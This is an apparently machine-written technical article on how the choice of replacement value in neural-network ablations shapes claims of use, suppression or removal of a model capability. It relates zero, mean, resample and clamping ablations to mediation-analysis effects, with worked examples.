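# How the Replacement Value Shapes Claims That an Intervention Removed a Model Capability

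## What it means to say a capability was removed

In an ablation, a researcher overwrites part of a neural network's internal state while it processes an input, then measures the effect on the output. Ablations are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Some researchers use ablations to find the parts of a language model that matter for a task, and others use them to try to make a model forget something, such as hazardous biology.

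An intervention that removes a value inside a network must replace it with another, such as zero, an average, a value from another input or a negative number. The result depends on this choice, so a model's failure on questions it used to answer does not by itself show that the capability is gone.

### Activations, components and features

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes that list through many layers. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a running list for each token carries information from layer to layer. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which mainly move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Both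 write to the stream by addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have made their addition. Since the output of each head is one term in a sum, a researcher can change that term alone. Everything after it then recomputes from the altered stream. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are all components in this sense.

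Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features, directions in a network's activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of the 34 million responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

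The SAE works in two steps. An encoder computes a value for each feature,

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. A decoder then multiplies each value by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds the results up again:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the feature values, which pushes most values to exactly 0 on any given token. The ReLU prevents negative values. Other common SAE designs select the active features differently, but their features are also positive when active and 0 otherwise.

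The reconstruction is imperfect. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which can leave a sizeable remainder. If a researcher swaps the activation for an edited reconstruction, that remainder disappears as well, and the measured damage mixes the edit with the SAE's own error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a form of the edit that avoids this by adding only the change. For a single feature with value $f$ and new value $a$, it is

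$$h' = h + (a - f)\,d$$

They also warn that a 0 does not necessarily mean the information is missing. A more specialised feature sometimes represents a general property along with its own, and the feature named for the general property then does not activate.

### What an intervention writes

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses $M_A(x, a)$ to denote the model $M$ run on input $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$ instead of $A(x)$, the value it would have computed. The kinds of ablation differ only in where $a$ comes from. When $a$ is fixed in advance, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the replacement a hard intervention, meaning that a constant replaces the rule that normally produces the variable.

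Suppose a feature is 0 on nine out of ten tokens and 8 on the tenth, which always concerns viruses. The table shows four replacement values, where $X'$ is another input drawn at random and the negative number is −20.

| Intervention | Model run | Value written where the feature was 8 | Value written where it was 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $M_A(x, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
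| Resample ablation | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | 0 nine times in ten, otherwise 8 | 0 nine times in ten, otherwise 8 |
| Negative clamping | $M_A(x, -20)$ where $A(x) > 0$ | −20 | 0 (unchanged) |

Zero is this feature's most common value, so zero ablation changes nothing on nine tokens in ten. It can change an attention head's output more, because that output can have an average far from zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation specific to the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The feature's value of 8 likewise splits into a mean of 0.8 and a deviation of 7.2.

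Mean ablation sets this feature to 0.8, a value it never takes. The mean also depends on the texts used to compute it. Over a set of virology abstracts in which the feature fires on half the tokens, the mean would be 4, so mean ablation would write a value five times as large. Resampling also writes 0.8 on average, but each value it writes is one the feature actually takes. However, it sometimes writes an 8 on a token that has nothing to do with viruses.

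Negative clamping differs from zero, mean and resample ablation in two ways. First, it moves the stream 28 units along the feature's direction, three and a half times as far as zero ablation, and gives the feature a value that the encoder cannot output (a failure of what statisticians call positivity). Second, the replacement still depends on the input. Li and Janson call an ablation total only if the replacement is independent of the input. The other three methods meet this condition, but clamping a feature only where it was active does not. In the example, −20 appears exactly where 8 used to, so the signal is reversed and enlarged but not deleted, and any later layer that can tell −20 from 0 can still detect that the token concerns viruses. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used this kind of clamp in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* to try to remove biology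 knowledge from small models.

Two other replacements are common. Counterfactual patching replaces the activation with $A(x')$, where $x'$ is an input that differs from $x$ in one chosen respect, such as the names in a sentence. Optimal ablation, proposed by Li and Janson, uses the single constant that reduces task performance the least.

### Use, suppression and removal

Suppose one of these interventions makes a model fail a test on viruses. A paper might report that the model relied on the feature, that the intervention stops the model from answering, or that the model has lost the knowledge. These are separate claims, and different observations would contradict them.

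A claim of *use* means that, in the ordinary, unedited model, the feature helped produce the answer on inputs of this kind. If the output stays the same when the feature moves between its ordinary values, 8 and 0 in the example, that is evidence against the claim but does not quite refute it. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a model may have redundant routes to an answer, so it can still produce the answer without a feature that it does use. To refute the claim, a researcher must also control what the rest of the model receives, as mediation analysis does when it separates direct from indirect effects.

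Errors in the other direction are also possible, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model has three activations, which are (2, 0, 1) on one input and (0, 0, 0) on another. Its output is the second activation plus the third, so it produces 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. The first activation does not affect the output, and the second is 0 on both inputs, so the third accounts for the whole difference. A researcher tests the direction that mixes the first two activations equally, and patches its value from the first input into the run on the second. The activations become (1, 1, 0) and the output rises to 1. By the usual standard the patch has worked perfectly, but the third activation did not change. The patch used the difference in the first activation, which later layers ignore, to change the second, which was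 inactive on both inputs.

*Suppression* means that the behaviour does not appear in the model's outputs on a stated range of inputs while the intervention runs. If the model still answers correctly more often than chance, including when a question is rephrased or its answer options are reordered, that contradicts the claim. It does not matter how the intervention works, so a filter that blocks every sentence containing the word "virus" could count as suppression even though it changes no activations.

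*Removal* is the strongest of the three claims. It means that the model no longer holds the information, so any procedure that recovers the information without supplying it from outside contradicts a claim of removal. For an intervention on activations, switching it off is always such a procedure, whatever the replacement value. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method changes only activations and leaves the original knowledge in the weights. Even in principle, an ablation of activations could show only that information failed to pass a certain point while the ablation was running.

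Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make trained models forget, makes similar distinctions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks three levels from weakest to strongest: behavioural suppression, knowledge that is weakened but not entirely gone, and true forgetting. These levels matter in practice because they correspond to different attackers. Suppression may hold against someone who can only send ordinary prompts, but only true forgetting would hold against someone who has the weights. The survey calls true forgetting an open challenge for large models.

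*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" to mean removing the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters. A developer can do this by retraining without the data, but the new model may still produce what the developer wanted gone, because models generalise. The paper's example is a model that never saw a copyrighted image of Spiderman but can still draw something that resembles him. A model can therefore keep a capability after the data has been removed in this sense.

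### Why a lower score does not decide between them

A score measures a model's output, and several different changes inside the model can lower it by the same amount. Li and Janson distinguish two of them. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which leads the model to treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that no training input produced. A drop caused by deletion is evidence that the model used the deleted information, but a drop caused by spoofing may only show that the model does badly when its activations contradict each other.

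An ablation may also lower accuracy on a task by damaging the model generally. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and MLP blocks that seemed to matter most for each of six tasks in five language models, then set those components to zero. Under one of their two methods for choosing components, ablating a task's own set reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. Under the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, so the problem is not universal, but a researcher who tested only one task could not have noticed it. A repeat with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

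Even when a model scores zero, the capability may have been suppressed rather than removed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to compare how much information about a sensitive fact, such as the correct answer to a question, exists in the model's output and in its hidden representations. The information in the output can fall almost to zero if the decoder, the part of the model that turns representations into text, becomes insensitive to the fact. But the information in the representations depends only on the earlier layers, and it stays above zero however the decoder changes.

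An experiment on image classifiers shows the same gap. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied twelve unlearning methods to a pretrained model, with birds as one of the classes to forget. Retraining the model on the remaining classes brought its accuracy on birds to 0%, and so did a method that resets some of its layers. They then used an SAE to write the original model's bird features back into the middle layers. Accuracy on birds rose to between 96% and nearly 100% in the retrained model, depending on the layer, but stayed at 0% in the model with reset layers.

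Two models with identical scores were therefore in very different states. Jang and colleagues produced the recovery by taking the feature values from the original model and multiplying the difference by ten. This supplies the bird information from outside, so the recovery is good evidence that the retrained model's later layers can still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but weaker evidence that its earlier layers still compute those features. The replacement value also affects what a test for surviving knowledge can establish.

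Likewise, moving the virus feature from 8 to 0 might lower a test score by exactly as much as moving it from 8 to −20, but only the first change stays within what the model normally does. The two replacement values therefore support different claims.

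## How mediation analysis defines effects relative to a chosen level

Epidemiologists faced the problem of choosing a replacement value long before researchers began ablating neural networks. When they asked how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the answer depended on the level at which they fixed that variable. Mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies this question, has exact definitions for the effects that different replacement values produce.

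In mediation analysis, an exposure, such as a drug, affects an outcome, such as recovery. It may do so partly by changing a third variable, the mediator, which then changes the outcome. In an ablation study, the exposure is the input or some property of it, the mediator is the feature or component that the researcher overwrites, and the outcome is the model's output.

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that runs through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. The size of the direct effect therefore depends on which mediator is chosen. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, study how alcohol affects blood pressure through body mass index and through a liver enzyme. If body mass index were the only mediator in the analysis, any effect that runs through the enzyme alone would count as direct. In a language model, the direct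 effect relative to one SAE feature likewise includes any effect that passes through the thousands of other features.

### Controlled and natural effects

In 1986, James Robins gave the first formal definition of direct and indirect effects for exposures that change over time, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014). In 1992, he and Sander Greenland divided an exposure's effect into direct and indirect parts using a method that worked even when the exposure and the mediator acted on the outcome jointly. They used counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened to the same person under a different exposure. Pearl connected this approach to causal diagrams and distinguished controlled effects from natural ones in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001).

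Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect measures how much the drug helps when patients take aspirin as they do now, so it includes any effect of the extra aspirin. A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs to know the drug's effect when every patient takes a given dose of aspirin and when no patient takes any.

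Pearl calls the doctor's question prescriptive because the analyst prescribes the level of the mediator, aspirin. The answer is a controlled direct effect, and there is one for every dose. A descriptive question keeps each patient's aspirin at whatever that patient takes without the drug, and the answer is a natural direct effect. The natural direct effect would interest a manufacturer that plans to remove the drug's side effect. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons and in varying amounts, so no single dose would represent them.

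The natural and controlled direct effects can differ widely. One of Pearl's imagined patients takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the patient's untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is also zero if the analyst fixes aspirin at none, but it is a full recovery if the analyst chooses a normal dose.

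The chosen level makes no difference in a linear system, where the exposure and the mediator add separately to the outcome. More generally, controlled and natural direct effects are equal if the exposure and the mediator do not interact, as Howe, Smith and colleagues (2016) state in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*. Pearl writes that when the exposure and the mediator do interact, the levels "should be chosen carefully to represent the target policy under analysis".

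Some ablations have a target policy. If a developer plans to deploy a model with a feature fixed at −20, the controlled effect at −20 describes that model, even if the feature would never reach −20 on its own. Claims of suppression are prescriptive in this sense, which is Pearl's. Claims about what a model uses are mostly descriptive. A researcher who wants to know how the unedited model arrives at its answers doesn't plan to fix any feature, so a natural effect is closer to the question.

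### The definitions

Let $Y(x, m)$ be the output on input $x$ with the mediator at level $m$. This is the quantity that Li and Janson write as $M_A(x, a)$. Let $M(x)$ be the level the mediator takes on input $x$ when nobody intervenes, and let $x^*$ be a baseline input to compare with $x$. The total effect is the ordinary difference in output between the two inputs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))$$

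Two direct effects change the input while the mediator stays put. It stays at a level $m$ of the analyst's choosing in the controlled direct effect, and at its baseline level in the natural direct effect:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = Y(x, m) - Y(x^*, m)$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))$$

Two indirect effects change the mediator while the input stays put. The pure indirect effect keeps the baseline input, and the natural indirect effect keeps the original one:

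$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x^*))$$

For a population of patients or a set of prompts, each effect is the average of these differences. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl explains, fixing the mediator can block the indirect path, but no fixed value of the mediator blocks the direct path.

Pearl's patient makes the differences concrete. Let 1 stand for recovery, for taking the drug and for taking aspirin, and 0 for their absence.

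| Effect | Comparison for this patient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TE | Drug with the aspirin that follows, against neither | 1 |
| CDE(0) | Drug against no drug, without aspirin | 0 |
| CDE(1) | Drug against no drug, with aspirin | 1 |
| NDE | Drug against no drug, at the untreated level of aspirin (none) | 0 |
| PIE | Aspirin against no aspirin, without the drug | 0 |
| NIE | Aspirin against no aspirin, with the drug | 1 |

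Authors use the name "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. The NIE formula here is the one Gao and colleagues use, but Pearl gives the name to the quantity labelled PIE. For this patient, a paper that followed Gao and colleagues would report a natural indirect effect of 1, and a paper that followed Pearl would report 0. A glossary by Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, lists further names, including "total indirect effect" for NIE and "pure direct effect" for NDE. With the formulas given here, NDE and NIE always add up to the total effect. NDE and PIE do not always do so, and for Pearl's patient they add up to 0 although the total effect is 1.

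The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on which input is the baseline. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, imagine that the severity of heart disease is the product of smoking and blood pressure, and that blood pressure rises in step with smoking. Under the standard formulas, the whole effect is indirect, through blood pressure, when smoking goes from 0 to 1, but direct when smoking goes from 1 back to 0.

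Kawakami and Tian consider this paradoxical and propose measures that add up the effects of many small changes in exposure. These measures require an exposure with ordered levels, which a pair of matched prompts usually lacks. The same reversal can therefore occur when a researcher patches a feature between two runs. Copying the feature's value from a successful run into a failing one may have no effect, even though copying in the other direction makes the answer wrong.

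Natural effects are also controversial in medicine because the term $Y(x, M(x^*))$ combines a person's outcome under one exposure with the same person's mediator under the other, and nobody can observe both. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, argue that the assumptions needed to estimate such a quantity can never be tested, and that it corresponds to no action anyone could take. Their example is hormone therapy, mammograms and breast cancer. A health service can offer mammograms to a well-defined group of women, but it cannot arrange for untreated women to have exactly the mammograms they would have had on hormone therapy. They recommend controlled direct effects instead.

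The objection about observation largely disappears for neural networks. Robins and Greenland had pointed out that the comparison would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment, but a researcher can run the same model twice. The researcher records $M(x^*)$ from a first run on $x^*$, writes that value into a second run on $x$, and reads off $Y(x, M(x^*))$ exactly. The objection about policy is still relevant, because no one plans to deploy a model that receives one input while one of its features reflects another. That objection does not count against natural effects as evidence of how the unedited model works.

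Confounding is also less of a problem in a network than in medicine. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, note that even a perfect randomised trial is not enough to determine how much of an effect passes through a mediator, because the trial randomises only the treatment. In a network, the researcher sets both the treatment and the mediator. Nguyen and colleagues also require that the treatment come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome, which the order of the layers guarantees.

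The consistency condition requires an intervention to have one definite meaning. If two papers both report zero ablation of an SAE feature, their effects "at level 0" can still differ if one replaces the model's activation with the whole edited reconstruction and the other adds only the change from the edit to the original activation. Positivity requires that the chosen level can occur for the kind of case under study, a condition that negative clamping violates.

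### Four components of a total effect

The controlled direct effect changes with $m$ because of interaction: the input makes more difference to the output at some levels of the mediator than at others. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist and biostatistician, separated this interaction from mediation by dividing the total effect into four parts, which Gao and colleagues write for any reference level $m^*$:

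$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{CDE}(m^*) + \mathrm{INT_{ref}}(m^*) + \mathrm{INT_{med}} + \mathrm{PIE}$$

The reference interaction, $\mathrm{INT_{ref}}$, is the amount by which the input's effect changes when the mediator moves from the reference level to its baseline level:

$$\mathrm{INT_{ref}}(m^*) = [Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))] - [Y(x, m^*) - Y(x^*, m^*)]$$

This part involves interaction but not mediation, since it can be large even if the input has no influence on the mediator. The mediated interaction, $\mathrm{INT_{med}}$, involves both. It is the further change in the input's effect when the mediator moves from its baseline level to the level it takes on $x$:

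$$\mathrm{INT_{med}} = [Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x^*, M(x))] - [Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))]$$

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) uses simplified medical examples to distinguish mediated interaction from pure mediation. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if it stops. This effect is a mediated interaction because the inflammation matters only while its cause is present. A high dose of radiation permanently damages the gonads, and the effect is pure mediation because the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues.

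Both patterns are possible in a language model. A feature for viruses might raise the probability of the answer "capsid" only if the rest of the model is also processing a question about viral structure. Adding the feature to a run on an unrelated question would then leave that probability unchanged, so PIE would be 0. Removing it from the original run would still greatly lower the probability, so NIE would be large. Their difference is the mediated interaction, because $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{INT_{med}} + \mathrm{PIE}$.

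The reference level affects only two of the four terms. Neither $\mathrm{INT_{med}}$ nor PIE contains $m^*$. In the formula for the reference interaction, the first bracket is the natural direct effect and the second is $\mathrm{CDE}(m^*)$, so

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m^*) + \mathrm{INT_{ref}}(m^*) = \mathrm{NDE}$$

whatever the value of $m^*$. If a different reference level lowers the controlled direct effect by some amount, it raises the reference interaction by exactly the same amount. Pearl's patient shows the shift.

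| Reference level | CDE | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | PIE | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aspirin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aspirin | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear model with one interaction term, which Kawakami and Tian use to illustrate the standard definitions, shows how much room this leaves. Leaving out random noise, the outcome is

$$Y(x, m) = \beta x + \gamma m + \delta x m$$

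and for an increase of 1 in $x$ the controlled direct effect is $\beta + \delta m$. Take $\beta = 1$ and a weak interaction of $\delta = 0.05$. Over a mediator's ordinary range of 0 to 8, the controlled direct effect goes only from 1 to 1.4, and a researcher who tried several values in that range would conclude that the level hardly matters. At −20 the effect is 0, and at −40 it is −1.

In a model of this form, a researcher can bring the controlled direct effect to zero by choosing an extreme enough level, however small the interaction is. A transformer is not linear, so its behaviour at ordinary levels does not determine its behaviour at −20, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly its components interact. But the example shows that an effect can disappear at an extreme level even if the mediator has very little influence at ordinary ones.

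### Proportion eliminated and proportion mediated

Researchers often turn these effects into percentages. The *proportion eliminated* is the share of the total effect that disappears when the analyst fixes the mediator at $m^*$:

$$\mathrm{PE}(m^*) = \frac{\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{CDE}(m^*)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

The *proportion mediated* is the share that runs through the mediator when nobody fixes anything:

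$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{\mathrm{NIE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

*Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* uses both the proportion mediated and the proportion eliminated. The exposure is earlier use of HIV drugs, the outcome is failure of the current treatment, and the mediator is drug resistance before that treatment begins. The proportion mediated is the share of the harm from earlier drug use that occurs because such use makes resistance more common. The proportion eliminated is the share that would disappear if resistance were fixed at zero, which the study compares to giving every patient a fully active combination of drugs. A hospital planning to test patients for resistance would want the proportion eliminated, even if little of the resistance came from earlier drug use.

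Subtracting one proportion from the other shows exactly where they differ:

$$\mathrm{PE}(m^*) - \mathrm{PM} = \frac{\mathrm{INT_{ref}}(m^*)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

The gap consists entirely of reference interaction, the part that involves no mediation and depends on the level. If there is no interaction, the two proportions are equal, but otherwise neither can be used in place of the other. For example, *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, a 2004 epidemiology paper, warns that if the pure indirect effect is 50% of the total effect, blocking the mediator would not necessarily prevent 50% of the cases that the exposure causes.

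Ablation studies can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to report a proportion eliminated as a proportion mediated. If a model's output differs by 10 points between two questions, and by only 1 point once a feature is set to −20, the proportion eliminated is 90%. Saying that the feature "accounts for" 90% of the model's ability to distinguish the questions would describe a proportion mediated, which the experiment did not measure. Igelström and colleagues make the same point about populations, writing that where there is interaction, the total effect minus the controlled direct effect can't be meaningfully interpreted as an indirect effect. In terms of the four components, that difference is the indirect effect plus a reference interaction of unknown size.

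Either proportion can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Pearl describes a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also reduces it by preventing pregnancies, which raise the risk. If the pill directly caused 3 cases and indirectly prevented 1, the total effect would be 2 cases and the proportion mediated would be −50%. A proportion eliminated above 100% means the controlled direct effect has the opposite sign to the total effect. In a language model, this would mean that holding the feature fixed had reversed the direction in which the output responds to the input.

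### Which effect each intervention estimates

The replacement values used in ablations correspond closely to these definitions. The mediator can be a single number. Nguyen and colleagues also allow several numbers treated as one block, such as a feature's values at every token of a prompt. In the table, $\bar m$ is the mediator's mean, $\hat m$ is the constant that optimal ablation uses, and $X'$ is again a random input.

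| Intervention | Output on input $x$ | Effect when compared with the same intervention on $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $Y(x, 0)$ | CDE(0) |
| Mean ablation | $Y(x, \bar m)$ | CDE($\bar m$) |
| Optimal ablation | $Y(x, \hat m)$ | CDE($\hat m$) |
| Fixed negative value on every input | $Y(x, -20)$ | CDE(−20) |
| Resample ablation | Average of $Y(x, M(X'))$ | Average of CDE($m$) over the levels drawn |
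| Counterfactual patching | $Y(x, M(x^*))$ | NDE, since the baseline value leaves the run on $x^*$ unchanged |

Zero, mean and optimal ablation therefore produce controlled direct effects, as the fixed negative value does. The four methods differ only in the level, so their results can disagree without any of them being wrong. A paper that reports the effect without the level leaves out part of the definition.

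Clamping a feature to −20 only where it was active does not always give a controlled direct effect. If both inputs activate the feature, the researcher obtains CDE(−20), just as with a clamp on every input. If only $x$ activates it, the researcher compares $Y(x, -20)$ with $Y(x^*, 0)$. These runs differ in the mediator's level as well as in the input, so the result is not a controlled direct effect at any level.

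Resampling sets the mediator to a random draw instead of a constant. Nguyen and colleagues call this a stochastic intervention, and they define a *generalized direct effect* as the effect of the exposure while the mediator follows a chosen distribution. In resample ablation, that distribution comes from the reference inputs. The generalized direct effect belongs to their broader class of *interventional effects*. In the best-known kind, the mediator follows the distribution it would have under a particular exposure, possibly within groups of similar people. Drawing replacement values only from inputs resembling $x^*$ would be close to this design.

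Resampling and mean ablation set a feature to the same average level, but they can give different results because the average effect over several levels generally differs from the effect at the average level. The earlier virus feature, for example, is 8 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest. Suppose a later layer passes on the answer, +1 or −1, when the feature exceeds 4, and outputs 0 otherwise. Mean ablation sets the feature to 0.8, so the layer always outputs 0 and the controlled direct effect is 0. Resampling sets the feature to 8 one time in ten, where the controlled direct effect is 2, and to 0 the rest of the time, where the effect is 0, so the average effect is 0.2.

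Counterfactual patching can yield both a direct and an indirect effect from one edited run. The researcher writes the mediator's value from the run on $x^*$ into the run on $x$. Comparing the result with the ordinary run on $x^*$ gives the natural direct effect, because only the input differs. Comparing it with the ordinary run on $x$ gives the natural indirect effect, because only the mediator differs. For the pure indirect effect, the researcher instead writes the mediator's value from the run on $x$ into the run on $x^*$.

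Most ablation studies do not report any of these direct effects, however. They report a score on one kind of input, such as accuracy on virology questions, before and after the edit. On a single input, the edit lowers the output by

$$D(x; m) = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, m)$$

whereas a controlled direct effect compares two inputs that are both under the edit. A short calculation connects them:

$$\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{CDE}(m) = D(x; m) - D(x^*; m)$$

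The part of the effect that the edit eliminates is therefore the difference between two ablation results, one for each input. A researcher can learn little about this difference from a large drop on one input, and has to run the edited model on both. For example, if a feature adds its value to every output, changing it from 4 to 0 lowers the output by 4 on both $x$ and $x^*$. The score may fall sharply if it depends on the output passing a threshold, but the output still distinguishes the two inputs exactly as well as before.

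### An example with one gate

A small example, constructed for the purpose, makes the effect of the level easy to follow. Questions on a certain topic have a right answer of $x = +1$ or $x = -1$. A topic feature $m$ equals 4 whichever answer is right, and the model's output is

$$Y(x, m) = x \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{m + 15}{15}\right)$$

The sign of the output is the model's answer. The feature acts as a gate. It holds no information about which answer is right, but it controls how that information affects the output. When $m$ is 4, the fraction is 19/15, the minimum caps it at 1, and the model answers correctly. Changing the right answer from −1 to +1 has a total effect of 2.

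| Level of $m$ | Output if $x = +1$ | Output if $x = -1$ | CDE($m$) | Reference interaction | Proportion eliminated | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| −30 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 4 | 200% | 0% |

At $m = 0$, the fraction is 1 and the output does not change. At $m = -15$, the fraction is 0, so the output is the same for both answers. At $m = -30$, the fraction is −1 and every answer is reversed. With each step down the table, the controlled direct effect falls by 2 and the reference interaction rises by 2, so their sum remains 2, the natural direct effect.

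The proportion mediated is 0% in every row because $M(+1)$ and $M(-1)$ are both 4. Patching the feature from one question into the other replaces 4 with 4, so PIE and NIE are both 0. This alone doesn't rule out the model using the feature in some other way, for instance to recognise the topic before it answers. But the output is also the same at every level from 0 to 4. If the feature is 0 on other topics, mean ablation and resampling would set it to levels in that range, so they would show no effect either. In the model's ordinary operation, the feature could be absent without changing these answers.

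A researcher who tried only −15 would see the model lose all ability to tell the answers apart. They could correctly claim that the edit suppresses the behaviour. But the model had not relied on the feature, and the feature had not stored the answers, since its value is the same for both. All of the eliminated effect is reference interaction, which appears only because −15 is far outside the range in which the gate stays open.

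The score can also mislead about how much information about the right answer reaches the output. On a test with equal numbers of each answer, the model at −15 has no information about which answer is right, and guessing would score about 50%. At −30 the output is always $-x$, so it still depends fully on the right answer. Reversing its sign would score 100%, even though the model itself scores 0%.

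## Experiments that apply several replacement values to the same component

Suppose a feature is 8 on half of a model's inputs and 0 on the rest. A later unit, the readout, fires whenever the feature is above 3, so it fires on exactly the inputs where the feature is active. A researcher applies zero, mean and resample ablation to the feature and records how often the readout fires. Mean ablation sets the feature to 4, and resample ablation sets it to 8 half the time and 0 otherwise.

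| Replacement | Readout fires on active inputs | Readout fires on inactive inputs | Correct on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Resample | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On active inputs, zero ablation makes the readout fail every time, mean ablation has no effect, and resampling makes it fail half the time. A researcher who tested only active inputs could report any of these results as the feature's importance.

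Under each ablation, however, the readout fires equally often on active and inactive inputs, so it no longer carries any information about which kind it received. Switching from an inactive to an active input had a total effect of 1 before ablation, but the controlled direct effect is 0 under all three ablations. The ablations delete the same information and differ only in how often the readout fires afterward. It never fires under zero ablation, always fires under mean ablation and fires at random under resampling.

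A knowledge test with only virology questions is one-sided in this way for a virology feature. If the feature is active on every question, the score after an ablation depends partly on which default the replacement value produces.

### Total ablation and the smallest possible loss

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a badly chosen replacement. They ask how well a model could have performed a task without a given component. Their loss measures how far the edited model's predictions move from the unedited model's, regardless of which answers are correct. It can therefore never be negative, and an edit that made the model more accurate would still have a positive loss.

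Their example of deletion and spoofing has two inputs and two labels. The model uses only one component to tell the inputs apart, and it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were deleted and the model responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. This second loss comes from spoofing, even though the replacement is a value the component often takes.

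A total ablation requires a replacement value that is independent of the input. Adding random noise to the original value is only a partial ablation, because some of the original signal survives. Counterfactual patching is also partial, because the matched input shares most of its words with the original.

Even mean ablation can fail to be total if the researcher computes a separate mean for each token position. If only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

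A short proof shows that no total ablation can have a lower loss than optimal ablation. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over the task when the component is fixed at $a$ on every input:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\; M_A(X, A(X))\big)\big]$$

The second term inside the loss is the unedited model's prediction. Any total ablation writes some value $R$, constant or random, that is independent of the input. Because of this independence, its loss is simply the average of $g$ over the values that $R$ takes, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged:

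$$\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Here $a^*$ is the constant that optimal ablation uses. The loss is $g(0)$ for zero ablation, $g$ at the mean for mean ablation, and the average of $g$ over the component's ordinary values for resampling. The proof does not cover partial ablations, where the replacement depends on the input. The extreme case is leaving the component alone, which has a loss of 0.

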